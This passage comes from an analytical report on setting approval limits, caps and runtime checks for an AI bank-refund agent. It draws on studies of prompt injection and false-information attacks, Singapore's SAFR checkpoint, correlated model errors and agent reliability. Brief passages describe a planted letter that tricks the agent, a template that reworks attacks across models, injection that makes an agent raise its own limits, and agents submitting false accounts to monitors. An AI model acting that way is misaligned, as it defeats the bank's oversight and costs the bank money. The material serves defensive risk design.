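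Agents may compare better with clerks than the term "prompt injection" suggests. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compared two attacks on trading agents and found that planted instructions worked 14% of the time and false information 62%. A clerk would probably ignore a line in a letter that orders the payment system to break its rules, but a good forged receipt could fool either. If false information is also the bigger danger in refund work, banks already accept much of the risk when they give a clerk a £5,000 limit.

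An attack that has worked on an agent can often work on it again, whereas a forged receipt that fools one clerk may not fool the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. In Uchibeke's test, by contrast, no attack got a forbidden payment out of more than five of the 14 models. Switching models might therefore stop a known attack, but a bank that runs every copy of its agent on the same model gives the attacker the same target each time.

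A low limit on each approval does little to stop repeated attacks, because an attacker who has found a letter that works can ask for less and write more often. In the hypothetical department, a £500 limit cuts the most the agent can approve in a day from £5 million to £500,000 if it handles 1,000 cases, but the maximum is £5 million again if 10,000 claims arrive.

The same is true of honest mistakes. The 900 smaller claims come to £180,000 a day, and an agent with a £1,000 limit that misread a change in refund policy could pay all of them without referring any. A person who reads every case before approving the refund can stop the error early. A fractional or probationary limit can't do this unless the bank also keeps count of what the agent has already approved.

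## The case for limiting totals, speed and repetition instead

A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy can make only about 25 mistakes a day, but an AI agent has no such natural limit. Supporters of the third answer say the bank should therefore replace the limits that human speed used to impose with explicit ones on how much an agent approves in total, how fast it works and how often it repeats itself. The £5,000 limit on each refund would then matter much less and could stay the same.

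The bank's systems can apply a value limit by comparing each refund with £5,000, but to limit totals they must also track what the agent has already approved. Card networks apply both kinds of limit to ordinary users. *What are Mastercard's transaction limits for account funding transactions (AFTs)?*, a help page from the payments company Checkout.com, gives the limits for these transactions, which move money from a card into another account: $25,000 for a single transaction and $50,000 a month to a user's own debit or prepaid accounts.

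### What each limit would stop

A cumulative cap limits losses from errors and thefts that are individually small but add up. The developer documentation of Apex Fusion, a blockchain project, pairs a per-transaction limit with a daily limit for agents that spend from a digital wallet. The first stops an agent from sending too much at once, and the second stops it from slowly draining the wallet.

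All copies of the agent have to share one cap. If each copy had its own, the bank would raise the total every time it started another copy, perhaps without anyone noticing. Suppose £1,000 of the day's shared cap is left, and two copies each check the remaining amount before approving an £800 refund. Each refund fits within the cap, but together they exceed it by £600. To prevent this, the bank has to subtract each refund from the remaining amount before the payment goes ahead, then add the money back if something later blocks the payment.

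A cap on cases per hour gives people time to notice a problem. It does little if nobody is looking, since an agent capped at 150 approvals an hour can still make 1,200 in an eight-hour day.

Caps can also cover only some of the agent's refunds. A cap per recipient limits how much a customer can get by repeatedly sending a letter that fools the agent. A cap per reason code (the label under which the department files a refund, such as "duplicate charge") limits the damage when the agent misreads just one rule.

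Hourly and daily caps reset automatically, so an error that reaches the cap on Tuesday can resume on Wednesday. A repetition limit doesn't reset until a person restarts the agent, ideally after reading some of its approvals. Rules on automated trading already use this kind of limit.

Some cases need a person because they are unusual, whatever their value. A bank might refer to staff any claim that fits no existing reason code, or that asks for money to be paid into a different account from the one the bank charged. The bank's systems should check for these signs independently of the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood a case may still report that it is sure.

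A delay before money leaves the bank makes later checks more useful. If an employee finds out at noon that the agent has been wrong since ten, the bank can cancel the refunds it hasn't sent yet.

A bank can also make an agent's authority lapse when the agent's model or instructions change. Dimitriadis advises reassessing controls after an update, but somebody has to remember to do it. If the bank ties the authority to one version of the agent, a new version can't approve anything until a person grants it authority again.

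These limits offer little protection if the agent can change them. Apex Fusion's list of threats includes prompt injection that gets an agent to raise its own limits, and its remedy is to require a human to confirm any change.

### Singapore's design for checking actions before they happen

The bank needs a checkpoint between the agent's decision and the payment where it can apply these rules. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for one with financial and technology companies in a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, reports that eight industry members, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped write the paper. Boksic was writing for Treblle,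 which sells monitoring software that it presents as groundwork for SAFR.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it doesn't set supervisory expectations or anticipate future ones. In another legal commentary, *Singapore*, Charltons Quantum expects it to become more like a requirement anyway, because earlier MAS work on AI also began as voluntary guidance and now shapes the authority's discussions with the firms it supervises.

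Under SAFR, a bank first registers each agent and gives it a mandate that sets out what it may do. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the bank also fills a rulebook, the controls repository, with its own policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and any mandates from users. Some rules give a definite answer, such as whether an action would exceed an exposure limit. Others, Boksic writes, often give only a probability, such as whether the evidence for an action is good enough. Each institution configures its own rulebook, so a bank could enter a £5,000 value limit, a daily cap or both.

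Before each action, the agent must then submit a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. SAFR calls this record a governance envelope. Software first checks the agent's identity against the register, then compares the action with the rules. It then blocks the action, allows it, allows it but flags it for monitoring, or sends it to a person.

That choice depends on five factors: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how severely it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators and how unusual it is. An ordinary approval limit is based only on the amount of money. SAFR also criticises how firms bring in a person today. Boksic quotes its description of a typical referral as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record.

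The software records every outcome in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Each entry includes the agent's original declaration, its mandate, the outcome, the rules behind it and the time each stage took. After a bad refund, an investigator could use the log to find out whether the software failed to apply a rule or the bank had never written one.

Charltons Quantum compares the checkpoint to four-eyes approval, with code in place of the second person. Code checks for less than a colleague would, since it tests only for what somebody thought to write down. It may also rely on the agent's own account of what it did, and SAFR acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could make an agent submit an account that is consistent but false.

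How much this matters depends partly on how the bank installs the checkpoint. Fintech News Singapore describes two options. The agent can produce the record itself, or a gateway can intercept the instructions it sends to other systems. Even if the agent's stated reasons are false, a gateway can read the actual amount and account number, which is all the information most caps require.

In November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, discussed lessons from SAFR's first phase, mainly for agents that work for customers. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports his view that an agent needs stronger controls as its discretion and the impact of its actions grow. By that principle, an agent that judges whether a customer's story is credible should have tighter limits than one that reverses duplicate charges, even if both handle £300 refunds.

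### What Singapore tells other industries

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers agents in every industry. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. Applied strictly, this would require a person to approve every refund. But the framework also describes a looser arrangement where people approve only critical steps, such as payments above a predefined amount, which is an ordinary approval limit. It also suggests bringing in a person when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

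These checkpoints apply to single actions. The framework illustrates a limit on aggregate exposure, the total that an agent could commit, with a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside the agent's authority. Such a ceiling is harder to set for refunds, because a company knows its salaries in advance but has to guess how many customers will complain.

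A company can also limit an agent by type of work. Dayos, a software company, scored its IT support tickets on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the rest. A bank could sort refunds by reason code in the same way.

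IMDA also recommends several of the measures described above, including authority that expires after a set time or session and rate limits on an agent's use of tools. If the approval system fails, or an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the action should not go ahead. IMDA prefers limits built into the surrounding systems to instructions in a prompt, which fits the test results on prompt injection.

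### A limit schedule for the refund agent

Suppose the bank in the invented example normally approves 750 of its 1,000 daily refund claims, worth £300,000 out of £400,000. Its schedule for the agent could look like this, with every count covering all copies of the agent:

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of one refund | £5,000 | A person decides the case |
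| Total per day | £350,000 | People decide all further cases unless the head of department raises the cap |
| Approvals per hour | 150 | Further cases wait until the next hour |
| Per customer | Three refunds or £5,000 in 30 days | A person decides the case |
| Per reason code | Twice the code's usual daily total | People decide further cases under that code until the next day |
| Repetition | 100 approvals under one reason code | The agent stops using that code until an employee has read five of the files and restarts it |
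| Unfamiliar cases | No reason code fits, the refund exceeds the original charge, or it would go to a different account | A person decides the case |
| Delay before payment | Two hours up to £1,000, one working day above that | The money leaves unless an employee has cancelled the refund |
| Duration of authority | 90 days, or until the model, instructions, tools or refund policy change | The agent only prepares cases until the head of department renews its authority |

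The repetition limit takes up regular staff time. At 750 approvals a day, the agent stops seven or eight times, and employees read about 38 files, roughly what one clerk decides in a day and a half.

Most cases would be simple. Suppose the bank has charged a customer the same £300 fee twice. The agent finds both charges and requests a refund to the account that paid them. The bank's systems confirm that this version of the agent still has authority, that £300 is below £5,000 and that the refund breaks none of the caps. They subtract £300 from the day's remaining total, add one to the count for duplicate charges and log the approval. The money leaves two hours later without any employee having looked at the case.

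The schedule would make fraud harder for the customer with the planted letter, who claimed £300 and tried to get £4,900 sent to a new account. It sends a refund to a person if the amount exceeds the original charge or the money would go to a different account, and this refund meets both conditions. That person should see the bank's own record of the £300 charge, because the agent's summary may repeat the lie that a supervisor has agreed. If the account had a real £4,900 charge and the customer forged the evidence for a refund, the schedule might not stop the payment, though a clerk might also have approved it.

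A mistake about policy takes longer to catch. Suppose the bank decides to refund a £30 late-payment fee to customers who couldn't pay because its app was down, but the agent takes the instruction to mean that it should refund all late fees. The new instruction ends the agent's authority, so the bank tests it on 200 past complaints. Every late fee among them involves an outage, so the agent passes and the head of department renews its authority.

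Each of these refunds is small and goes to the right account. Even 1,000 of them would cost £30,000, far below the daily cap. But the agent has to stop after at most 100 approvals under that reason code. The employee then opens five files and finds that the customers simply forgot to pay. By then the agent has wrongly approved no more than £3,000, and the bank can still cancel the refunds from the last two hours.

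### Why the limit per refund could stay the same or rise

The schedule caps the agent's approvals at £350,000 a day unless someone raises the cap, whether the limit per refund is £500, £5,000 or £10,000. A bank that worries mainly about totals therefore gains little by cutting the £5,000 limit, and it would have to pay people to decide the extra referrals.

The bank might even go above £5,000 and let the agent refund obvious duplicate charges of up to £10,000, provided the money stays in an account at the bank. If the bank has plainly charged a customer £9,000 twice, the case is easy to decide, and it can probably recover a mistaken refund from one of its own accounts.

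IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. A supervisor with a £10,000 limit could therefore grant the agent the same limit, but a clerk could not. If the bank also applies the rule to totals, someone much higher in the approval matrix would have to set the daily cap, because it lets the agent commit £350,000.

The argument for a higher limit is weaker than the argument for an equal one. A cap on totals doesn't change how much the bank is willing to lose on a single unchecked decision. The one-day delay helps only if somebody checks the large refunds before the money is sent. If the delay does make a £9,000 refund safe for an agent to approve, it would probably do the same for a clerk.

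### Complexity, busy days and scattered errors

A clerk has to remember one number, while the agent's schedule has nine rules that the bank has to set, test and maintain. The rules can also interfere with one another. If the bank raises the limit per refund to £10,000 but forgets to raise the £5,000 cap per customer, every refund above £5,000 still goes to a person. Different agents' rules can clash too. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold.

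A bank also needs data to set these rules. Boksic warns that a trial of SAFR can turn into an 18-month infrastructure project if a firm doesn't already record what its agents do. Treblle sells such records, but the warning is reasonable because a bank can't cap a reason code at twice its usual daily total without knowing the usual total.

Caps can also halt legitimate work. Suppose a fault on a Friday makes the bank charge 3,000 customers £60 twice. Their claims are valid and come to £180,000, on top of the usual £300,000, so paying them all would exceed the daily cap. The repetition limit would stop the agent long before that. An employee who knows about the fault can distinguish this surge from a misread policy, but a counter can't, because both produce many similar refunds in a short time. The head of department could then raise the caps for duplicate charges until Monday, but doing so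 every time the agent stops would leave it with no effective limit.

Leaving the extra claims to people may not work either, because the clerks who used to handle them on busy days may be gone. If five remain and each decides 25 cases a day, 3,000 claims would take them 24 working days. The bank could avoid some of this delay by setting the daily cap high enough for its busiest day, but the agent could then make a much larger error on every other day.

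Errors with little in common are harder to catch. In the earlier example, the poor agent wrongly paid out £8,000 a day more than the good one. If those errors are spread over many customers and reason codes, normal variation in the daily total could easily hide them. The agent also chooses the reason code, so if it files bad refunds under several codes, by mistake or because of a planted instruction, each counter includes only some of them.

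Even an agent that approved every claim would make only 125 approvals an hour, below the limit of 150, and would take seven hours of an eight-hour day to reach the £350,000 cap. By then it would have approved about £87,500 in claims that the bank would normally have refused.

The file checks that come with the repetition limit would probably expose this agent sooner. If a quarter of its approvals are wrong, five randomly chosen files have about a 76% chance of including at least one bad refund, though the employee still has to recognize it. If only 3% are wrong, the chance falls to about 14%. To find errors that rare, the bank would have to read many more files than the schedule requires, or measure the agent's error rate before giving it any authority.

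## Whether one agent's errors cost more than those of many clerks

A bank that has measured an agent's error rate knows roughly how much the agent's mistakes will cost on average, but not whether they will come one at a time or all on the same day. Replacing 40 clerks with one agent could leave the average cost unchanged but make losses on the worst days much larger.

### The same average with worse bad days

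Suppose a department decides N cases a day, each with probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, however the cases are related. To find how far the daily number strays from that average, score each case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and any two scores have covariance rp(1 − p). Here r is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the cases go wrong independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Adding N variances and N(N − 1) covariances gives:

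Variance of the error count = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For the invented refund department, take N = 1,000 cases a day and p = 0.002, or one error in 500 cases:

| Correlation (r) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation | Days without an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 86% |
| 1 | 2 | 45 | 99.8% |

At r = 1, all 1,000 cases fail together on one day in 500. The 86% in the middle row relies on the formula and on a further assumption, a standard model in which the error rate varies at random from day to day. In that model, a day with any errors has 14 on average, and about one day in 100 has 50 or more.

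The formula multiplies the correlation by N − 1, so even a correlation of 0.05 greatly increases the variance when N is large. The variance is 2.2 times as large for one clerk with 25 cases a day and 51 times as large for an agent with 1,000.

If each error costs the bank the whole £400 of an average claim, the department loses an average of £800 a day in every row of the table. At r = 1, it loses nothing on 499 days out of 500 and £400,000 on the other. A large bank can absorb that, so the wider spread of daily losses may not matter much for refunds alone. It matters more for business loans, where one bad day could cost far more, or if a regulator would investigate 1,000 wrong decisions in one day but not two a day.

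Spreading losses across many agents reduces the reserve each one needs, but by less if they share a model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated customer-service agents and calculated the reserve each would need to cover its recoverable financial losses in all but the worst 1% of outcomes. An agent on its own needed $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent, because their large losses rarely coincided, and $782 if they shared one model. The two economists work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Their inputs are illustrative, so the pattern is more useful than the dollar amounts.

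The simulation also shows that the average loss rises when an attack makes errors more frequent, larger and harder to reverse all at once. Multiplying the three separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the true figure was $1,775. A letter that fools a refund agent could have the same effect if it makes wrong refunds both more frequent and larger.

The correlation between errors, r, can be low even when one model handles every case. Suppose an agent always misjudges claims about foreign-currency fees, and these turn up at random, about one claim in 500. Its errors then occur independently, as the clerks' errors might, although they all have the same cause. The correlation rises when something affects many cases at once, such as a new instruction that the agent misreads, a fault in the account data or a forged receipt that customers pass around.

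### How much can go wrong before anyone notices

The formula covers a single day, but a misreading of a rule can continue until somebody finds it. Exposure before detection is the most a bank could wrongly approve between the start of an error and its discovery. It equals the number of cases per day times the number of days until discovery times the approval limit.

| Who misapplies the rule | Time until discovery | Cases | Limit per case | Exposure |
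| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clerk | Five days | 125 | £5,000 | £625,000 |
| The agent | Five days | 5,000 | £5,000 | £25 million |
| The agent, with a lower limit | Five days | 5,000 | £125 | £625,000 |
| The agent, with faster discovery | One working hour | 125 | £5,000 | £625,000 |

The bottom two rows show two ways to reduce the agent's exposure to that of one clerk. A £125 limit would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, because even the department's 900 smaller claims average £200, so a large share of the work would go back to people. Discovering an error within an hour is more practical, particularly if a cumulative cap or repetition limit stops the agent before anyone has to notice a problem.

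These exposures are maximums, and a real error would usually cost far less. The department normally refuses a quarter of the £400,000 that customers claim each day. If the agent approved everything for five days, it would wrongly pay out £500,000, compared with £12,500 for a single clerk who did the same. Losses would approach £25 million only if a very large number of claims came in just under the limit, or if a fault inflated the amounts.

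In both comparisons the agent's figure is 40 times the clerk's, because the agent takes all the cases of the 40 clerks it replaced. An agent that replaced five clerks would have five times one clerk's exposure. But if each clerk is as likely as the agent to misunderstand a rule, the 40 clerks' misunderstandings come 40 times as often and are one fortieth the size, so the average doesn't change.

While customers send in 1,000 claims a day, the agent's speed has almost no effect on how many claims it gets wrong before someone discovers the problem, because an agent that decides each claim in two seconds still has to wait for the next one. But if 1,000 claims build up over a holiday weekend, the agent could decide all of them in about half an hour, and discovery within an hour would come too late.

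Speed matters much more when the agent can create its own work. A bank might ask it to search every customer's account for mistaken fees and refund them without waiting for complaints. The number of cases then depends on how many accounts the agent can read, which could be a million in a night. A software fault can also make a system repeat an action it has already completed, as happened at the brokerage Knight Capital in 2012. In either situation, the agent could put thousands of times as much money at risk as a clerk, regardless of how many clerks it replaced.

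Longer tasks also add to the risk. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps before a review. With their normal setting of 0.4% per step, an agent has a 4.7% chance of doing some harm in 12 steps and a 9.2% chance in 24.

### Years of wrong refusals at Wells Fargo

A shared error can do great damage even without speed if it lasts long enough. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used software to help decide which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. Faulty formulas overstated the attorneys' fees in the calculation, so some borrowers who should have qualified failed the test.

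Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018, saying about 625 customers had missed out on a loan modification and about 400 of them had lost their homes. It set aside $8 million for them and said it had fixed the software in late 2015, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo*. Fortune (2018) reported that three months later the count had grown to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, and the bank now said the error had lasted from March 2010 to April 2018.

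The number of mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes grew again, to about 3,200, with compensation of about $77.2 million, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting or denying the bureau's findings. Separately, customers who had lost their homes sued. In 2020 a federal judge approved a settlement of $18.5 million, on top of $15 million that the bank had already paid them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). A further $21.8 million followed in January 2022, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*.

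Spread over eight years, 870 wrong refusals come to about two a week. A cap on decisions per hour would have had no effect on refusals this infrequent, and a counter designed to detect sudden surges would probably have missed them. In the exposure calculation, the number of cases per day was tiny, but the number of days was close to 3,000.

An approval limit wouldn't have prevented these refusals either, because it restricts how much of the bank's money somebody can commit, and turning down a borrower commits none. A refund agent with a limit of only £50 could still refuse every valid claim it received, unless the bank had people check its refusals.

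The Wells Fargo software was a set of formulas rather than an AI agent, so it would have given the same borrower the same wrong answer every time. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might get the same case right on a second attempt. How much this protects a bank depends on how often models repeat their mistakes.

### How often language models repeat their mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking a question and, if the answer was wrong, asking it 15 more times. It counted an error as self-consistent if every new answer had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's answers did little or no better than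 chance at detecting self-consistent errors.

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 with this reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. With reasoning on, the probability of a match ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across five sets of questions, and was higher than with reasoning off in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also cut, by a factor of 2.7, the share of problems that the models got wrong about half the time or more. A bank that switched reasoning on would probably get fewer errors, and the remaining ones would be more alike.

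A bank also shouldn't assume that the most consistent model is the safest. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on medical questions and found that the more self-consistent ones reproduced more of the mistakes in a clinician-confirmed set, even after controlling for their scores on a medical exam benchmark. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic didn't predict where the mistakes would be.

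None of these results can be used as r in the variance formula, because they come from asking the same question repeatedly, while a refund agent decides 1,000 different claims. They do apply when many claims raise the same question, such as whether a new policy covers late fees unrelated to the outage. An agent that misreads that policy will probably misread it again in the next case, and so will every copy of it.

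Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so having another company's model check the agent's decisions may miss some of its errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

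An agent either pays a refund claim or refuses it, so two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree. The bank therefore needs to know how often they are wrong on the same claims. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model had made self-consistent errors. That figure excludes questions on which the Llama model made the error only some of the time, but it suggests that a different model would catch many errors that the agent itself never would.

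The closest comparison with people comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people who answered the same questions. Predicting events is also quite different from applying a refund policy.

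Most of these experiments used older models than a bank would choose in late 2026, and all of them used test questions rather than live bank work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that agents built on the same model may fail together, but that evidence of this from deployed systems "remains limited". So there is good reason to expect a refund agent's errors to be more correlated than those of 40 clerks, but nobody has published a number a bank could put into the formula.

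### Whether a shared error is easier to find

Supporters of equal limits can reply that an error repeated 1,000 times is much easier to notice than one repeated 25 times. The exposure calculation used five days before discovery for both the clerk and the agent, so it could overstate the agent's exposure.

Suppose reviewers read one file in every 50, chosen at random, as the decisions come in. On average, 50 wrong decisions will pass before they read one, whether a clerk or the agent made them. If every decision is wrong, a clerk reaches that number in two days and the agent in 24 minutes. At £5,000 a case, both have an exposure of £250,000, even though the agent works 40 times as fast.

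This works only if the reviewers keep up with the agent. If they read the same number of files at the end of each day, they will find the clerk's error after about 63 cases on average, but the agent will have made 1,000 wrong decisions before they open the first file. The agent's exposure is about 16 times the clerk's. A bank could remove most of this difference by spreading the same number of reviews through the day.

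A person can read a bad file without recognising that it is bad. Wells Fargo became aware of the problem with its attorneys' fees in late 2013, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but concluded that it had not affected borrowers' chances of a loan modification. The bank also tried to correct the fees, but didn't learn until March 2018 that the correction had failed. The law firm WBK says the bank had detected the error twice before it put a comprehensive fix in place.

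When a bank employs many clerks, it can also spot mistakes by comparing their work. If one clerk refunds every late fee and the other 39 don't, that clerk's totals will stand out. With a single agent, the bank can compare this week's refunds only with those of earlier weeks, when the policy or the mix of claims may have been different. Customers who receive too much are also unlikely to report the error.

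Once the bank understands the error, the agent has a clear advantage because the bank can correct and test one instruction instead of retraining 40 people and hoping they all remember. The bank can also search the agent's log for every case the old instruction affected. But a wrong correction will also be wrong in every case, as the failed repair at Wells Fargo was.

### Clerks who share a faulty manual

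Clerks can all make the same mistake. If an error in the training manual leads all 40 of them to refund every late fee, they will get the same cases wrong as an agent with the same instruction. In five days they could decide 5,000 cases and approve up to £25 million, as the agent could. The factor of 40 applies only to mistakes that one clerk would have made alone.

The same order against Wells Fargo describes a much larger example. From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts with deposits that might be fraudulent, and employees reviewed them. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all the money in all of the customer's accounts, rather than just the suspect deposit. Customers lost access to their funds for at least two weeks on average. More than a million customers were affected, and the bank agreed to pay them over $160 million.

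Branch employees at the bank also handled requests from car-loan borrowers who wanted to make a payment toward their loan's principal. From November 2012 until at least August 2018, the employees couldn't warn borrowers about overdue amounts that such a payment wouldn't cover, because the bank hadn't given them that information. Nearly 210,000 accounts ended up worse off than they could have been. Many employees made the same errors because they all followed the same practice or lacked the same information.

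These two failures reached far more accounts than the mortgage software did, although losing a home is much worse than losing access to an account for two weeks. They show that a bank should compare its agent with the whole department it replaces, including the manual, rather than with one clerk multiplied by 40. They don't show that clerks and agents are equally prone to correlated errors.

Clerks and an agent differ most when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose 40 clerks each have a 10% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. On average, four will misread it and get 100 cases a day wrong between them. An agent with the same 10% chance will usually get all 1,000 cases right, but one time in ten it will get them all wrong, so it also averages 100 wrong cases a day. The clerks, however, will disagree with one another, so somebody will probably ask the supervisor why a colleague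 is refunding every late fee, and the supervisor can then rewrite the instruction.

Copies of one agent are less likely to disagree in this way, because they tend to repeat the same misreading. Whenever a bank changes an instruction, it could recover some of the benefit of disagreement by running a different company's model on a sample of the agent's cases. If the two models often disagree about late fees, an employee should reread the new instruction before the agent decides another 1,000 claims.

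## Whether an agent's competence can be shown as a clerk's is

In the invented refund department, a new clerk might take a training course and then decide cases for a few weeks while a supervisor checks each one. After that the clerk gets a limit, and inspectors read some of the files, perhaps one in 50. A clerk who decides 25 cases a day gets through about 6,000 in a year, so the inspectors would read about 120. After a few good years the bank may raise the limit.

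The bank can put an AI agent on much the same probation as a clerk. Before the agent starts, the bank can also have it decide thousands of closed claims overnight, which would take a clerk months.

### What a run of clean cases proves

If an agent's true error rate is p, its chance of deciding n independent test cases without an error is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An agent that makes no errors in n cases therefore has an error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making none.

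| Clean cases | Error rate below about |
| --- | --- |
| 120 (one clerk's inspected files for a year) | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 4,800 (the inspected files of all 40 clerks) | 0.06% |

The inspectors read 4,800 files a year, but that is an average of only 120 for each of the 40 clerks, so they learn little about any one clerk. If a single agent had decided all 4,800, they could set a limit on its error rate 40 times as tight as the limit for one clerk, and that limit would apply to every copy of the agent.

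A bank can accept limited evidence of a clerk's competence because it already knows a lot about people. A clerk who has handled 120 claims properly won't be confused when the next customer writes "give me my money back" instead of "I request a refund". No bank tests clerks for that kind of confusion, but it has to test an agent for it.

At the same error rate, an agent also makes errors more often than a clerk because it handles more cases. With a rate of 0.1%, an agent handling 1,000 cases a day would make one error a day on average, while a clerk would make one about every eight weeks.

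Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The bank can allow a few errors if it tests more cases. One error in about 4,750 cases, or two in about 6,300, supports the same conclusion as none in 3,000.

To test the agent, the bank also needs to know the right decision on each claim. Closed claims come with the clerks' decisions, but if the clerks got 2% of the 3,000 wrong, an agent that made no mistakes would appear to have made 60. To measure an error rate as low as 0.1%, the bank has to pay experienced staff to decide the claims again.

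### Why 3,000 cases may count for far fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 claims fall under 60 refund rules, with 50 claims under each. An agent that misreads a rule may get all 50 of its claims wrong, so once the bank has seen a few claims under a rule, the rest add little evidence. If claims under the same rule have correlation r, a rough correction is to divide 3,000 by 1 + 49r. At r = 0.5, the 3,000 claims provide about as much evidence as 118 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. The bank then has no better evidence about the agent than it gets about one clerk from inspected files. Adding more claims of the same kinds would barely help, so the bank needs claims that differ more from one another.

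Large claims are harder to test because they are scarce. Only one claim in ten in the department exceeds £1,000, so a random sample of 3,000 contains about 300 of them. Even if the agent gets all 300 right, its error rate on large claims could still be 1%, or one wrong decision a day. That would cost far more than one wrong decision on an average claim, because the average large claim is £2,200 and the average claim is £400. The bank can fix this by including more large claims in the test, since the department receives 1,500 of them in 15 working days.

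Live claims will also differ from closed ones. A closed file may contain notes that a clerk added after the decision, which reveal what it was. The customers in those files were writing to clerks, but some future customers will learn what the agent accepts and word their claims to match, or try prompt injection.

A test can also completely miss that the agent has misread the policy, as it did with the late fees in the earlier example. Testing the agent on 3,000 past complaints instead of 200 would not have helped if every late fee among them involved an outage. Staff who know the policy have to write test cases where a likely misreading would give a different result from the correct reading.

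### How reliable current agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests consisted of 165 general tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

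The researchers scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. All the models scored low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on other attempts, even though the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones.

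Most of the agents coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. So a test with one wording of a bank's refund policy may not predict how an agent will behave after somebody tidies up the text.

In the airline tasks, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Newer models were also generally better at giving higher confidence to the airline tasks they got right than to those they got wrong, but they did not improve in this way on the general tasks. A refund agent might therefore be able to refer the claims it is unsure about, as a sensible clerk would.

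Twenty-six tasks are too few to justify an approval limit. An agent that solved all of them would have shown only that its error rate was below about 11%, and repeating each task five times doesn't produce 130 independent tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks because another team had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. A bank should check its own answer key just as carefully.

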